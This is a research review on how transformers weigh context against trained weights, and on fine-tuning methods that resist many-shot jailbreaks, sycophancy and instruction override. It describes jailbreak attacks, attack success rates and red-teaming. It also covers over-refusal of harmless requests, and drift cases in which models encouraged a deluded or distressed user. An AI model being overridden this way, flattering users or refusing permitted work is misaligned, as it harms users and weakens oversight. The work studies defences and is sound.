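How much a network relies on its context also depends on how useful context was during training. Small transformers are well suited to testing this because researchers build the training data themselves and know whether the right answer could come from the weights, the context or both.

### Earlier work on handwritten characters

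Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models learn in context when their developers had not set out to teach them to. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A network read eight images with their labels and then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training. In sequences they called "bursty", the ninth image's character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could either copy the label from its context or remember it from earlier training.

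They then tested in-context learning with unfamiliar characters given arbitrary labels, and memorisation with familiar characters that were missing from the context. In-context learning grew stronger with burstier sequences, with more characters to memorise, and when a character could have several labels and only the context showed which one applied. Memorisation usually weakened as in-context learning improved. The exception was training data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, much like words in ordinary language. Networks trained on such data memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context.

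Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then faded. The networks came to rely on memorised labels, although they could have answered every training sequence correctly by copying from the context.

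Making the networks deeper did not stop in-context learning from fading. Penalising large weights did, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks, but those networks memorised little or nothing. Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space inside a network, since in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. They did not test language models, and they suggested that the mix of common and rare words in language may delay the fading there.

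### Separating stability from reliability

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, draw on biology to explain when each strategy should dominate. They compare in-weights learning to genetic encoding and in-context learning to plasticity. Their example of plasticity is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine only if it detects chemicals released by predators.

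According to evolutionary theory, plasticity pays when conditions keep changing and an animal has a reliable cue to the current ones. If conditions stay the same, selection can build the trait in, as in Waddington's experiments on genetic assimilation. Ku and colleagues therefore varied two things. Task stability is how far the correct answers stay the same over the course of training. Cue reliability is how well the examples in a single prompt indicate the correct answer. They did this in two tasks:

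- **Sine curves.** The network saw 10 points from a curve *y* = *A* sin(*x* + *φ*) and had to predict the height of the curve at another *x*. Between training steps the curve changed by the rule *θ*ₜ = *αθ*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ̃*ₜ, where *θ* stands for *A* and *φ*, and *θ̃* is a fresh random draw. With *α* at 0, every step brought an unrelated curve, and with *α* at 1 the curve never changed. Adding random noise to the 10 points made them less reliable.
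- **Characters.** Every Omniglot character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled images, one of which was the same character as the query. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability *ρ*. From one training step to the next, each hidden label stayed the same with probability *γ*. Stability was *α* = 2*γ* − 1, which is 0 if the label is a coin toss at every step and 1 if it never changes.

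The networks were four-layer transformers, each trained for 50,000 steps with 128 prompts per step. For each task, the researchers combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability and trained three networks on each combination.

### The preference score

To find out which strategy a network was using, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from a new random task that conflicted with the current training task. They measured how far its answer was from the one the prompt implied (*E*_context) and from the one that training implied (*E*_weights), then calculated

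preference for context = *E*_weights / (*E*_context + *E*_weights)

A score near 1 means the network followed the prompt, and a score near 0 means it ignored the prompt and answered from its weights. Suppose the prompt implies a height of 1 and the training curve a height of 0. A network that answers 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 from the prompt's height and 0.81 from the curve's, so it scores 0.99. An answer of 0.7 scores 0.84, so the score exaggerates a moderate leaning towards one side. The character task used log loss instead of squared error.

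This test resembles in-context override on a very small scale, because the context contradicts something that training stored in the weights.

### What determined the preference

In both tasks, the networks relied less on context as the task became more stable, and this reliance collapsed as *α* approached 1. (One heading in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formula, graphs and surrounding text support it.) The networks relied more on context when the examples were more reliable, especially when the task kept changing. In the character task, reliability mattered most over a wide range, and stability had a large effect only above about 0.95.

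The settings help explain why the collapse came so late. With 1,623 characters and 128 prompts per step, each character was the query about once every 13 steps. The table shows how often a network that perfectly remembered the last correct label would still be right 13 steps later. These figures are calculated from the settings, not measured in the trained networks.

| Stability (*α*) | Average steps before a label changes | Chance that the remembered label is still right |
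|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 99.4% |
| 1 | Never changes | 100% |

If the prompt is right 95 per cent of the time, even this ideal network should follow the prompt when stability is 0.99 and follow its memory only when stability is 0.999.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the remembered label is still right. When memory and prompt disagree, Bayes' rule gives

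log-odds that the prompt is right = −log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) + log(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the effect of contrary text, with a starting point followed by a rate of change. For an ideal learner, a more stable task therefore lowers the starting point of the contrary answer, and less reliable cues lower its rate of change. Ku and colleagues did not vary the number of contrary examples, so their scores cannot show whether these effects are also separate in real networks.

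When the labels in the prompt were always correct, networks in the character task kept relying on context even if the hidden labels never changed. This goes against the prediction from evolutionary theory that a stable environment will eliminate plasticity, because plasticity uses resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising the labels was too difficult.

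Another possibility is that training in the newer study ended too soon. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with unchanging labels and correct contexts, and in-context learning began to fade only after 500,000 steps, 10 times as many as in the newer study. The networks and tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but in-context learning in the newer study may also have faded with more training.

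### Which strategy appears first

Networks sometimes changed strategy during training, in opposite directions on the two tasks. With stable characters, networks first copied labels from the prompt and gradually shifted to using their weights. With sine curves at a stability of 0.8, they used their weights first and the prompt later.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. A transformer's attention layers can easily find a matching image and copy its label, whereas memorising 1,623 labels takes many examples. A single sine curve is easy to store in the weights, but fitting a new curve to 10 points requires the network to learn a regression procedure. To check this, they trained networks in conditions where only one strategy could work and added up each network's loss over training. The total was lower with context for characters and with weights for curves.

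In the sine task, however, a higher *α* also narrows the range of curves, because the update rule makes each curve a weighted average of many random draws. At *α* = 0.8, the curves' height and position vary only about a third as much as at *α* = 0. A network could therefore do fairly well early on by storing the average curve, without tracking changes. The character task avoids this problem because, at any stability below 1, each label is still 0 about half the time and 1 the rest.

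In a more direct test, the researchers made memorisation easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with stability at 0.999 and cue reliability at 0.95. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random draws on average with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100. With the full set, networks preferred context throughout. With 100 characters, they used their weights at first, scoring below 0.2, and switched to context later. This is good evidence that the difficulty of each strategy affects which one a network adopts first.

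The later switch to context is harder to explain. A label changed only once in 2,000 steps on average, while one prompt label in 20 was wrong, so a network that kept its memory up to date should have continued to use it. Part of the reason may be that Ku and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the weight updates during training. This would have made it harder for the weights to keep up with changing labels, while copying from the prompt would have worked as well as before. They did not test this explanation.

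### Reliability that training builds in

Dunlap and Stephens's fruit flies showed the same dependence on past reliability. They evolved to learn more from whichever cue had been the better sign of bad food.

A newer experiment shows what can happen when reliability changes after training. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that could include a description of the task, in this case a rough guess at the numbers that defined it. For some networks the description was always about the right task, and for others it was about an unrelated task 10 per cent of the time. When a prompt contains no examples, the best policy is to multiply the guess by the probability that it is relevant, which is 0.9 for the second group.

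Networks trained on descriptions that were 90 per cent reliable gave them a weight of about 0.88. They kept to this weight in a test where every description was relevant, so they got only 60 per cent of the benefit an ideal predictor would have got. Training had limited how much they relied on the descriptions, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the limit was now too strict. A fly from a lineage in which colour was a poor guide would be at a similar disadvantage if colour became reliable.

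Large language models are less tied to their training in this respect, because a prompt can specify how reliable a description is. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested came close to the ideal predictor's accuracy when they could reason before answering. Without reasoning, the models relied far too little on very specific descriptions. This flexibility is useful but may also be a weakness. If a model relies more on text described as reliable, a user could try to override the model's values by vouching for misleading material.

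### From labels to values

None of these networks had values, and Ku and colleagues describe their tasks as simplifications of the language that large models learn from. The closest example to a trained value in these experiments comes from *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned a network to keep its predictions below a fixed limit, but it exceeded the limit more often as its context included more examples above it.

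Still, the results suggest why a language model's context might override its weights. Pretraining documents vary enormously, but each one mostly keeps to the same subject and style, and these conditions favour reliance on context. Post-training is more stable in the values it teaches, since an honest reply is right in almost every conversation.

That stability may not be enough to make a model resist its context. If the user in a training conversation is polite and reasonable, a model can produce a good reply either because its weights favour good replies or because the context does. This resembles the character task with perfectly reliable labels, where networks kept following the prompt even though the answers never changed. Further training on ordinary conversations might therefore add little resistance. Conversations in which the context points to the wrong reply should add more, because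 following the context increases the loss only in those conversations. Researchers have tried training language models on misleading contexts of this kind.

### Whether predictability supports the analogy

Ku and colleagues claim only that weights and genes face a similar problem of adapting to statistical patterns, not that gradient descent works like genetic change. Even this claim needs care, because the theory's central term, "change", is flexible enough for the theory to fit a wide range of results. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report broad agreement that the predictability and timescale of change help determine when learning evolves, but they also found that the meaning of "change" varies considerably across theoretical models. It also differs between the two transformer tasks: in one, a curve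 moves gradually, and in the other, labels flip.

A more serious problem is that the main result can be explained without evolution. The formula for weighing a remembered label against a prompt comes from probability theory, and any system that makes good predictions should approximate it. Training would be almost as likely to produce networks that ignore unreliable prompts if it were nothing like natural selection, so this finding gives the analogy very little support.

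People show the same pattern within a single lifetime. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of small transformers versions of the same puzzle. Seven pictures and seven numbers alternated around a ring, and a picture appeared in the middle. During training, a participant could find the number for the middle picture either by remembering it or by discovering a rule, which was to find the matching picture in the ring and move three places clockwise. Some groups saw all the pictures equally often, while others saw a few of them again and again.

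| Test for people | All pictures equally common in training | A few pictures very common |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures, where only the rule helps | 86% correct | 17% correct |
| Familiar pictures missing from the ring, where only memory helps | 7% correct | 97% correct |

Transformers and people responded to the two kinds of training in much the same way. When memory and the rule gave different answers, both tended to use whichever their training had favoured. The human participants acquired both strategies by ordinary learning, with no selection between generations, so the pattern fits Byrnes's comparison of training to a lifetime as well as it fits Buckman's comparison of training to evolution.

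Not every adaptive system behaves this way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained two older types of network, which learned the task but did not use the context effectively, and Chan and colleagues found the same with recurrent networks. A learner must be capable of both strategies before predictability can shift it from one to the other. In learners that are, the shift is to be expected, whether or not they resemble evolving populations.

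The differences between the systems are more informative. People learned better when they saw varied examples early in training, but transformers did not. Transformers and animals may also differ in which strategy is more demanding. Flexibility is more demanding for animals, but developers can make memorisation more demanding for a network by penalising large weights, as Singh and colleagues did.

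These experiments modestly favour the gene view in the dispute over resistance, because training reduced the influence of context in the same circumstances in which selection reduced the influence of a cue on flies. Nobody chooses the circumstances in natural selection, but developers can decide how often a model's training contexts will mislead it.

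## Fine-tuning experiments: training language models to resist their context

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that ordinary safety training increased the amount of contrary context needed to override a model's values but did not change the rate at which added context took effect. As the earlier worked example shows, such training only postpones the override, and each increase in context window size offsets some of the delay. Later experiments have tried to change the rate itself by training models on the kinds of context that mislead them.

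### Training a model to recover

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Arora and colleagues had found that this post-trained model still became more likely to behave harmfully after enough examples of harmful behaviour in its context. In some of the training examples, an assistant insulted the user, or answered questions that safety training had taught the model to refuse, between 8 and 65 times in a row before giving a civil answer or a refusal. Ackerman and Panickssery computed the loss only on this final reply, so the model was trained to recover from bad behaviour, not to produce it.

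The other training examples guarded against side effects. They included ordinary conversations about science and daily life, and number sequences that the model could continue only by working out the pattern from its context.

For the test, the researchers placed between 0 and 48 contrary examples before each of 100 questions and measured the average loss per token on a bad reply, which is higher when the reply is less likely. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the loss. The slope is the change in log loss for each doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means more examples make the bad reply more likely, and a slope of zero means they have no effect.

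Chat models use special markers to separate a user's words from the model's replies. A company that hosts a model can remove these markers from user input so that a user's text does not look like something the model wrote. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning, with the markers removed from user input in both cases.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
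|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Harmful requests, same source as the training set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning without the precaution changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001. The resulting model's slopes for the three sets of harmful requests were −0.011, 0.010 and 0.002.

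### Why this is control of the rate

The insults give the clearest evidence. The intercept, which reflects how unlikely an insult is at the start, did not change with training, but the slope rose from −0.013 to slightly above zero. If training had only made insults less likely at the start, the intercept would have risen and the slope would have stayed the same.

The model's actual replies agree with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, rated the following shares of replies appropriate when the researchers left the markers in place:

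| Contrary examples (insults) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 58% | 98% |
| 48 | 4% | 100% |

A tester who used no contrary examples would have found no difference between the two versions.

A slope above zero means that more insults in the context make another insult less likely. This happens because, in the training conversations, a long run of bad replies always came before a good one. Once a model has learned this pattern, further bad replies are evidence that a good one is coming. In the odds formula, such text now fits the trained behaviour better than the unwanted one, so the logarithm that sets the rate is negative.

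For harmful requests from the training source, fine-tuning raised the intercept and made the slope about 40 per cent less steep. Resistance also carried over to requests from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, though these requests were of the same general kind.

Models with the same slope can behave very differently. With the markers removed, the original model on insults and the fine-tuned model on the first set of harmful requests both had a slope of −0.013. After 48 examples, two AI judges approved only 27 and 46 per cent of the original model's replies to the insult tests, but 98 and 97 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies to the harmful requests. Slopes are therefore comparable only within one test set. They also can't be converted directly into the rate in the odds formula, because that formula uses log-odds, not the logarithm of a loss.

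### Side effects and the projected limit

To check that the fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless context, Ackerman and Panickssery had it label each digit in a string as even or odd. It received no instructions, only up to 64 solved strings to learn from, and did as well as the original model.

The researchers tested the original and fine-tuned models on 200 harmless requests that sound harmful and 200 requests that a model should refuse. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and refused at least as many of the harmful ones. Its score on a standard test of conversation held steady. But in long, friendly conversations, AI judges preferred the original model's replies when comparing the two side by side. When they rated replies singly, they found both models equally appropriate, so the difference seems to be one of style. The researchers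 suspect that including more varied ordinary conversations in the training set would reduce it.

The researchers also tried two other approaches. Adding vectors to the model's internal activity either did too little or disrupted its handling of ordinary text. Training on the bad replies as well as the final good one flattened the slopes very well, but the researchers judged it too dangerous because the model might be learning to behave badly.

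On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative after training, so enough examples should override the training. From the judges' ratings, the researchers estimated that bad replies on this set begin when the average loss falls to about 1. They projected that the fine-tuned model would reach that point at about 256 (2⁸) examples. These would take up about 32,000 tokens, four times the window they worked in but only a small part of a million-token window.

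The projection is rough. A line that starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.013 per doubling reaches zero after 7.7 doublings, or about 200 examples. If it falls by 0.011 per doubling, the slope measured without the precaution about markers, it reaches zero after 9.1 doublings, or about 550 examples. Both figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the 48 examples in the test.

### How far this conflicts with the 2024 result

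Some of the apparent conflict comes from treating ordinary safety training and training aimed at contrary context as the same thing. The original Llama model had received ordinary safety training, and its slopes were still negative. But part of the conflict is real, because Anil and colleagues also tried training on good replies that followed contrary examples, and that barely changed the rate either.

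The length of the training conversations is a likely reason. The 2024 experiments trained on at most 10 contrary examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65. This fits the earlier suggestion that only long training conversations favour lowering the rate over lowering the starting point.

The tests also differed, because the 2024 experiments measured resistance at lengths beyond those in training, whereas the later study stayed within its training range. Its flat lines might therefore turn downwards at 200 or 500 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery think this unlikely, because the slopes in the 2024 work stayed the same into the hundreds of examples. This reply is weak, since those models were trained differently, and a model that has learned to resist 50 examples may not resist 500. Their better reply is that developers can train on longer conversations if resistance fails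 at greater lengths.

Model size could matter too. The later result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the 2024 work found that larger models learned faster from contrary examples, so their slopes may be harder to flatten. A good experiment would take several sizes of one model, train one copy of each on prompts with up to 10 contrary examples and another on prompts with up to 60, and test every copy on prompts with several hundred.

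Fine-tuning can change the rate in at least one small model over the context lengths used in training, so the 2024 result no longer supports the general claim that it cannot. It is still uncertain whether the change lasts through a context of a million tokens.

### Answering a loaded prompt as if it were plain

Ackerman and Panickssery had to supply a good reply for every training conversation, whereas consistency training gets the reply from the model itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when asked directly, but gives a wrong answer when the user mentions preferring it. Developers can record the model's answer to the plain question and train it to give the same answer when the prompt mentions the preference.

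Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this method on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version trains the model to give matching replies to the two prompts. The other trains it to have matching internal activity while it reads the part that the prompts share.

They trained separately against sycophancy, which here means adopting a user's wrong answer, and against disguised harmful requests that get past a model's refusals. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

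| Test | Before | After matching replies | After matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly (after sycophancy training) | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with disguised harmful requests, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complied with disguised harmful requests, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
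| Answered harmless requests that look harmful, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |

Matching replies nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, of which the test included only 105. These requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the figure overstates how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. Some other training settings caused fewer needless refusals but lost part of the safety gain. The researchers left out the usual training examples that teach a model to answer such requests, and they expect adding them to help.

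Smaller models gained more on sycophancy. Training Gemma 3 27B to match its own replies raised the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent, with no loss of general knowledge. Using the model's own current replies seems to matter. When the researchers trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its general-knowledge accuracy fell to 66.4 per cent and it became more sycophantic.

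The method teaches a model to treat part of its context as an unreliable cue. In the sycophancy training, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so an ideal learner would stop following it, much as the flies discounted colour where it was a poor guide to quinine. But a model trained this way might also ignore a user who is right, just as Nguyen and colleagues' small transformers kept discounting descriptions even once the descriptions had become fully reliable. Testing the trained models with both correct and wrong suggestions would show whether they weigh a user's opinion or disregard it.

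### Correcting the model's own mistakes

The method of matching replies has another limitation. It trains on fixed answers, so it never shows the model how to proceed from the mistakes that the model itself makes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, addressed this in work from May 2026. Their method has four steps:

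1. The model reads the loaded prompt and writes a reply.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt.
3. For each token in the reply, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give it.
4. Training changes the first model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's.

The comparison for each token is

*δ* = log *p*(token | loaded prompt, current weights) − log *p*(token | plain prompt, original weights)

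where both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. Suppose the user has wrongly insisted on answer C. If the current model gives "C" a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, *δ* is about 2.3, and training pushes the probability of "C" down. If the two models agree, *δ* is zero and that token calls for no correction.

Across three models, the new method cut the sycophancy rate from 15.4 to 8.1 per cent, while training on fixed replies cut it to 11.2 per cent. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. For disguised harmful requests, the researchers trained on only 100 requests and tested on 100 others. They also trained an attacking model against each defended model, a harder test because the attacks adapt to the defence. The new method resisted about 99 per cent of the time, while the undefended models almost always failed. The comparison with fixed replies is less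 clear, because the paper gives their average success rate as 87 per cent in the abstract and about 95 per cent in the results.

The new method also did less damage to other abilities. In the sycophancy experiment, training on fixed replies lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. But in a separate experiment on safety warnings, it made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to refuse harmless requests.

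Both forms of consistency training need a model that already behaves well on plain prompts. They extend an existing behaviour to more contexts but do not create a new one. This lends some support to the gene view, on which only values that earlier training already favoured can become resistant. Other kinds of training are less restricted.

### Ranking instructions by their source

A developer may want a model to ignore only the added text that has no authority to change the model's behaviour. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source. Instructions from the company that runs the model come first, followed by those from the application's developer, then the user's, and last any text returned by a tool such as a web search.

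The rule starts with every possible reply and goes down the ranking. If *B* is the set of replies still allowed and *C* is the set that the next instruction allows, then

new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* otherwise

The model should follow a lower-priority instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-priority one. For example, if the company bans the word "pixel" and a user asks for its definition, the model should give the definition without using the word.

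The training tasks were easy apart from the conflict between instructions, and a short program marked each reply pass or fail. A second model kept searching for conflicting messages that the current version of GPT-5-Mini handled badly. Some tasks penalized needless refusals. In one, the prompt contained a password but said it was not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. When the researchers left such tasks out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

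After training, the model followed the ranking in 94.1 per cent of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1 per cent. Many of these tests used conversations quite unlike the training tasks. Paid testers who could revise their attempts defeated the original model on 36.2 per cent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 per cent, although they made more attempts against the trained one. The remaining override was not random, because another model trained by reinforcement learning to attack a frozen copy of the trained model gradually became more successful.

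In evolutionary terms, this training teaches the model to judge a message's reliability by its source rather than its topic. This is more selective than giving the whole context less weight. The model can still get the price of a train ticket from a web page, but an instruction on that page cannot overrule the user.

### Training a character

Character training is meant to make a set of traits part of how a model normally behaves. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They defined each character with about ten first-person statements. Another model used these statements to answer a large set of prompts in character. The researchers then trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own, without showing them the statements.

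Next, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on all of this text, hoping to add details of the character that the original statements had left out.

They tested resistance in two ways. One was to tell the models, in eight different wordings, to stop playing a role. On average, the trained characters survived this better than characters set by a prompt or by steering the model's internal activity. The other was to begin a conversation with a reply from the original model, then ask the trained model to continue. A classifier tried to recognise the character in the continuation, with these scores out of 1:

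| Model | First stage of training only | With reflections and conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One earlier reply is very little contrary context, so these scores cannot separate a model's starting point from its rate of change. The classifier may also be detecting manner of speaking more than values. Still, the range of characters matters for the choice between the reach view and the gene view. The original models' post-training had favoured a helpful assistant, yet the same fine-tuning procedure produced traits as different as sarcasm and malice. Developers can therefore make characters other than the existing default resistant to context, though the pretraining text probably contained many examples of all these characters. A moral code that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

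### What gradient descent can correct

All these methods change how a model responds to a particular context. For a conversation with contrary context *c* and a good reply *y*, one step of fine-tuning is roughly

change in weights = *η* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *c*, weights)

where *η* is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction in weight space that most increases what follows it. The calculation uses the words of the context, the words of the desired reply and the weights that connect them.

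Natural selection has much less to work with. In the simplest form of an equation named after the geneticist George Price,

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is an individual's value for some inherited trait and *w* is its number of offspring. Cov, the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Everything an animal learned in its life enters through the single number *w*, so selection cannot penalise one wrong lesson and spare the rest of the animal's behaviour.

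Guo and colleagues' method was closer to selection than the others because it graded each reply only as a pass or a fail. But each grade still applied to one reply in one conversation, and training made that reply more or less likely accordingly. Their success suggests that developers can get broad resistance without specifying every word of a good answer. None of these experiments compared gradient descent with selection among many varied models, so the results show that direct correction works, but not how much better it is than selection.

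Developers can also decide where to apply the correction. Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompt pairs where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one. Guo and colleagues looked for new failures as the model improved, which counteracts the fading of selection pressure seen in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Character training has a similar result to genetic assimilation. Waddington bred flies that lacked a wing vein even without the heat that had once been necessary, and character training produces a model that shows a character without the prompt that once produced it. But Waddington had to breed from flies that already carried suitable genes, whereas Maiya and colleagues could write down the character they wanted, generate examples of it and adjust the model's weights to fit them.

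### What resistance costs and what it protects

People also use context to steer a model legitimately, and making it less responsive to context can interfere with this. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models may learn to ignore too much, including details that matter to the task. When a model is trained to rank its sources of instructions, the interference depends on who is steering. Guo and colleagues trained a model this way and found that, with a safety policy in the top-ranked instructions, its share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6 per cent before training to 0.7 per cent after. But its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and its score on a measure of what users like fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Those declines may have other causes, such as a change in style. If they do come from the ranking, the training has moved some control from users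 to the companies ranked above them.

Resistance also protects a model's disposition whether it is good or bad. The scores for trained characters are averages over all 11, including the malicious one, and nothing in the procedure depends on the traits being good. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training could likewise make a model consistently unsafe if its replies to plain prompts were already unsafe, and they removed such cases from their data. The fostered rams similarly kept a lasting preference for the wrong species. The danger is greatest when developers discover a flaw only after training has made it resistant, because a corrective instruction in the prompt is then less likely to work and they may have to retrain the model.

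## Observations of long conversations: how well trained character holds

The fine-tuning experiments measured resistance to text that researchers had written to mislead a model. Few users would write such text, but a model's behaviour can still shift during a long conversation. Studies of this persona drift use the term for changes in a model's style (how it writes, including how long its answers are and how much it hedges), its role (the character it presents itself as) and its values (which show in what it recommends, refuses or does). Only a change in values counts as in-context override, and style or role can change without one. For example, a model can become chatty without becoming dishonest, and a model playing a pirate can still refuse to help with a robbery.

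### Locating the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the trained role in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in these steps:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model filtered out responses that did not fit the role.
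3. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role.
4. They did the same for responses the model gave when told to behave normally, or when given no instructions.

The assistant axis is then

axis = average activation as the normal assistant − average activation across the other roles

A response that lies far along this direction comes from an internal state much like the normal assistant's.

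Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the researchers needed evidence that this one mattered. They left out the normal assistant, looked for the main way the role vectors differ from one another, and found a similar direction. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. When the researchers added the normal assistant, it fell almost at the very end of the consultants' side.

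Moving a model along the axis also changed its behaviour. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally still said it was a language model from Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models toward the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast them as a villain.

Two models that had only been pretrained also became more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people when they were pushed towards the assistant end of the direction. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant largely from characters already in the pretraining text, as Marks and colleagues suggested. This fits the gene view a little better than the reach view, because the trained role started from something pretraining had supplied.

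### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues next had the models hold conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. A more capable model played the user. They repeated the whole experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one simulated user had unusual habits.

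The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, none of whom had instructions to attack the model.

The researchers also compared about 15,000 user messages with the responses that followed. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept a model near the assistant end of the axis. Messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response.

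Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, this drift differs from the build-up of evidence in the Bayesian formula, and a steady slide may occur because the user's messages become steadily more intense. But the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history, because a distressed message late in a conversation usually follows many others like it. A better test would place the same message after different histories.

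### When a change of role changes values

The axis measures role, so the researchers tested its connection to values separately. They created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played some role and answered an innocent question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests. Models that started farther from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, and models near that end very rarely did.

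A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because it matters which role the model takes on. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant role, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A model that leaves its trained role is more likely to change its values, but the new role influences how they change.

Some conversations went badly even though no one had asked the model to play a role. Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. Llama supported a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that drift can affect a model's values but not how often it does.

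### Correcting drift while the model runs

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. Whenever a model's activations fall below it, the method raises them:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and *τ* is the minimum. If *τ* is 5, an activation at position 7 along the axis stays as it is, while one at position 3 has 2*v* added to bring it up to 5. The researchers set *τ* near the normal assistant's average position and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

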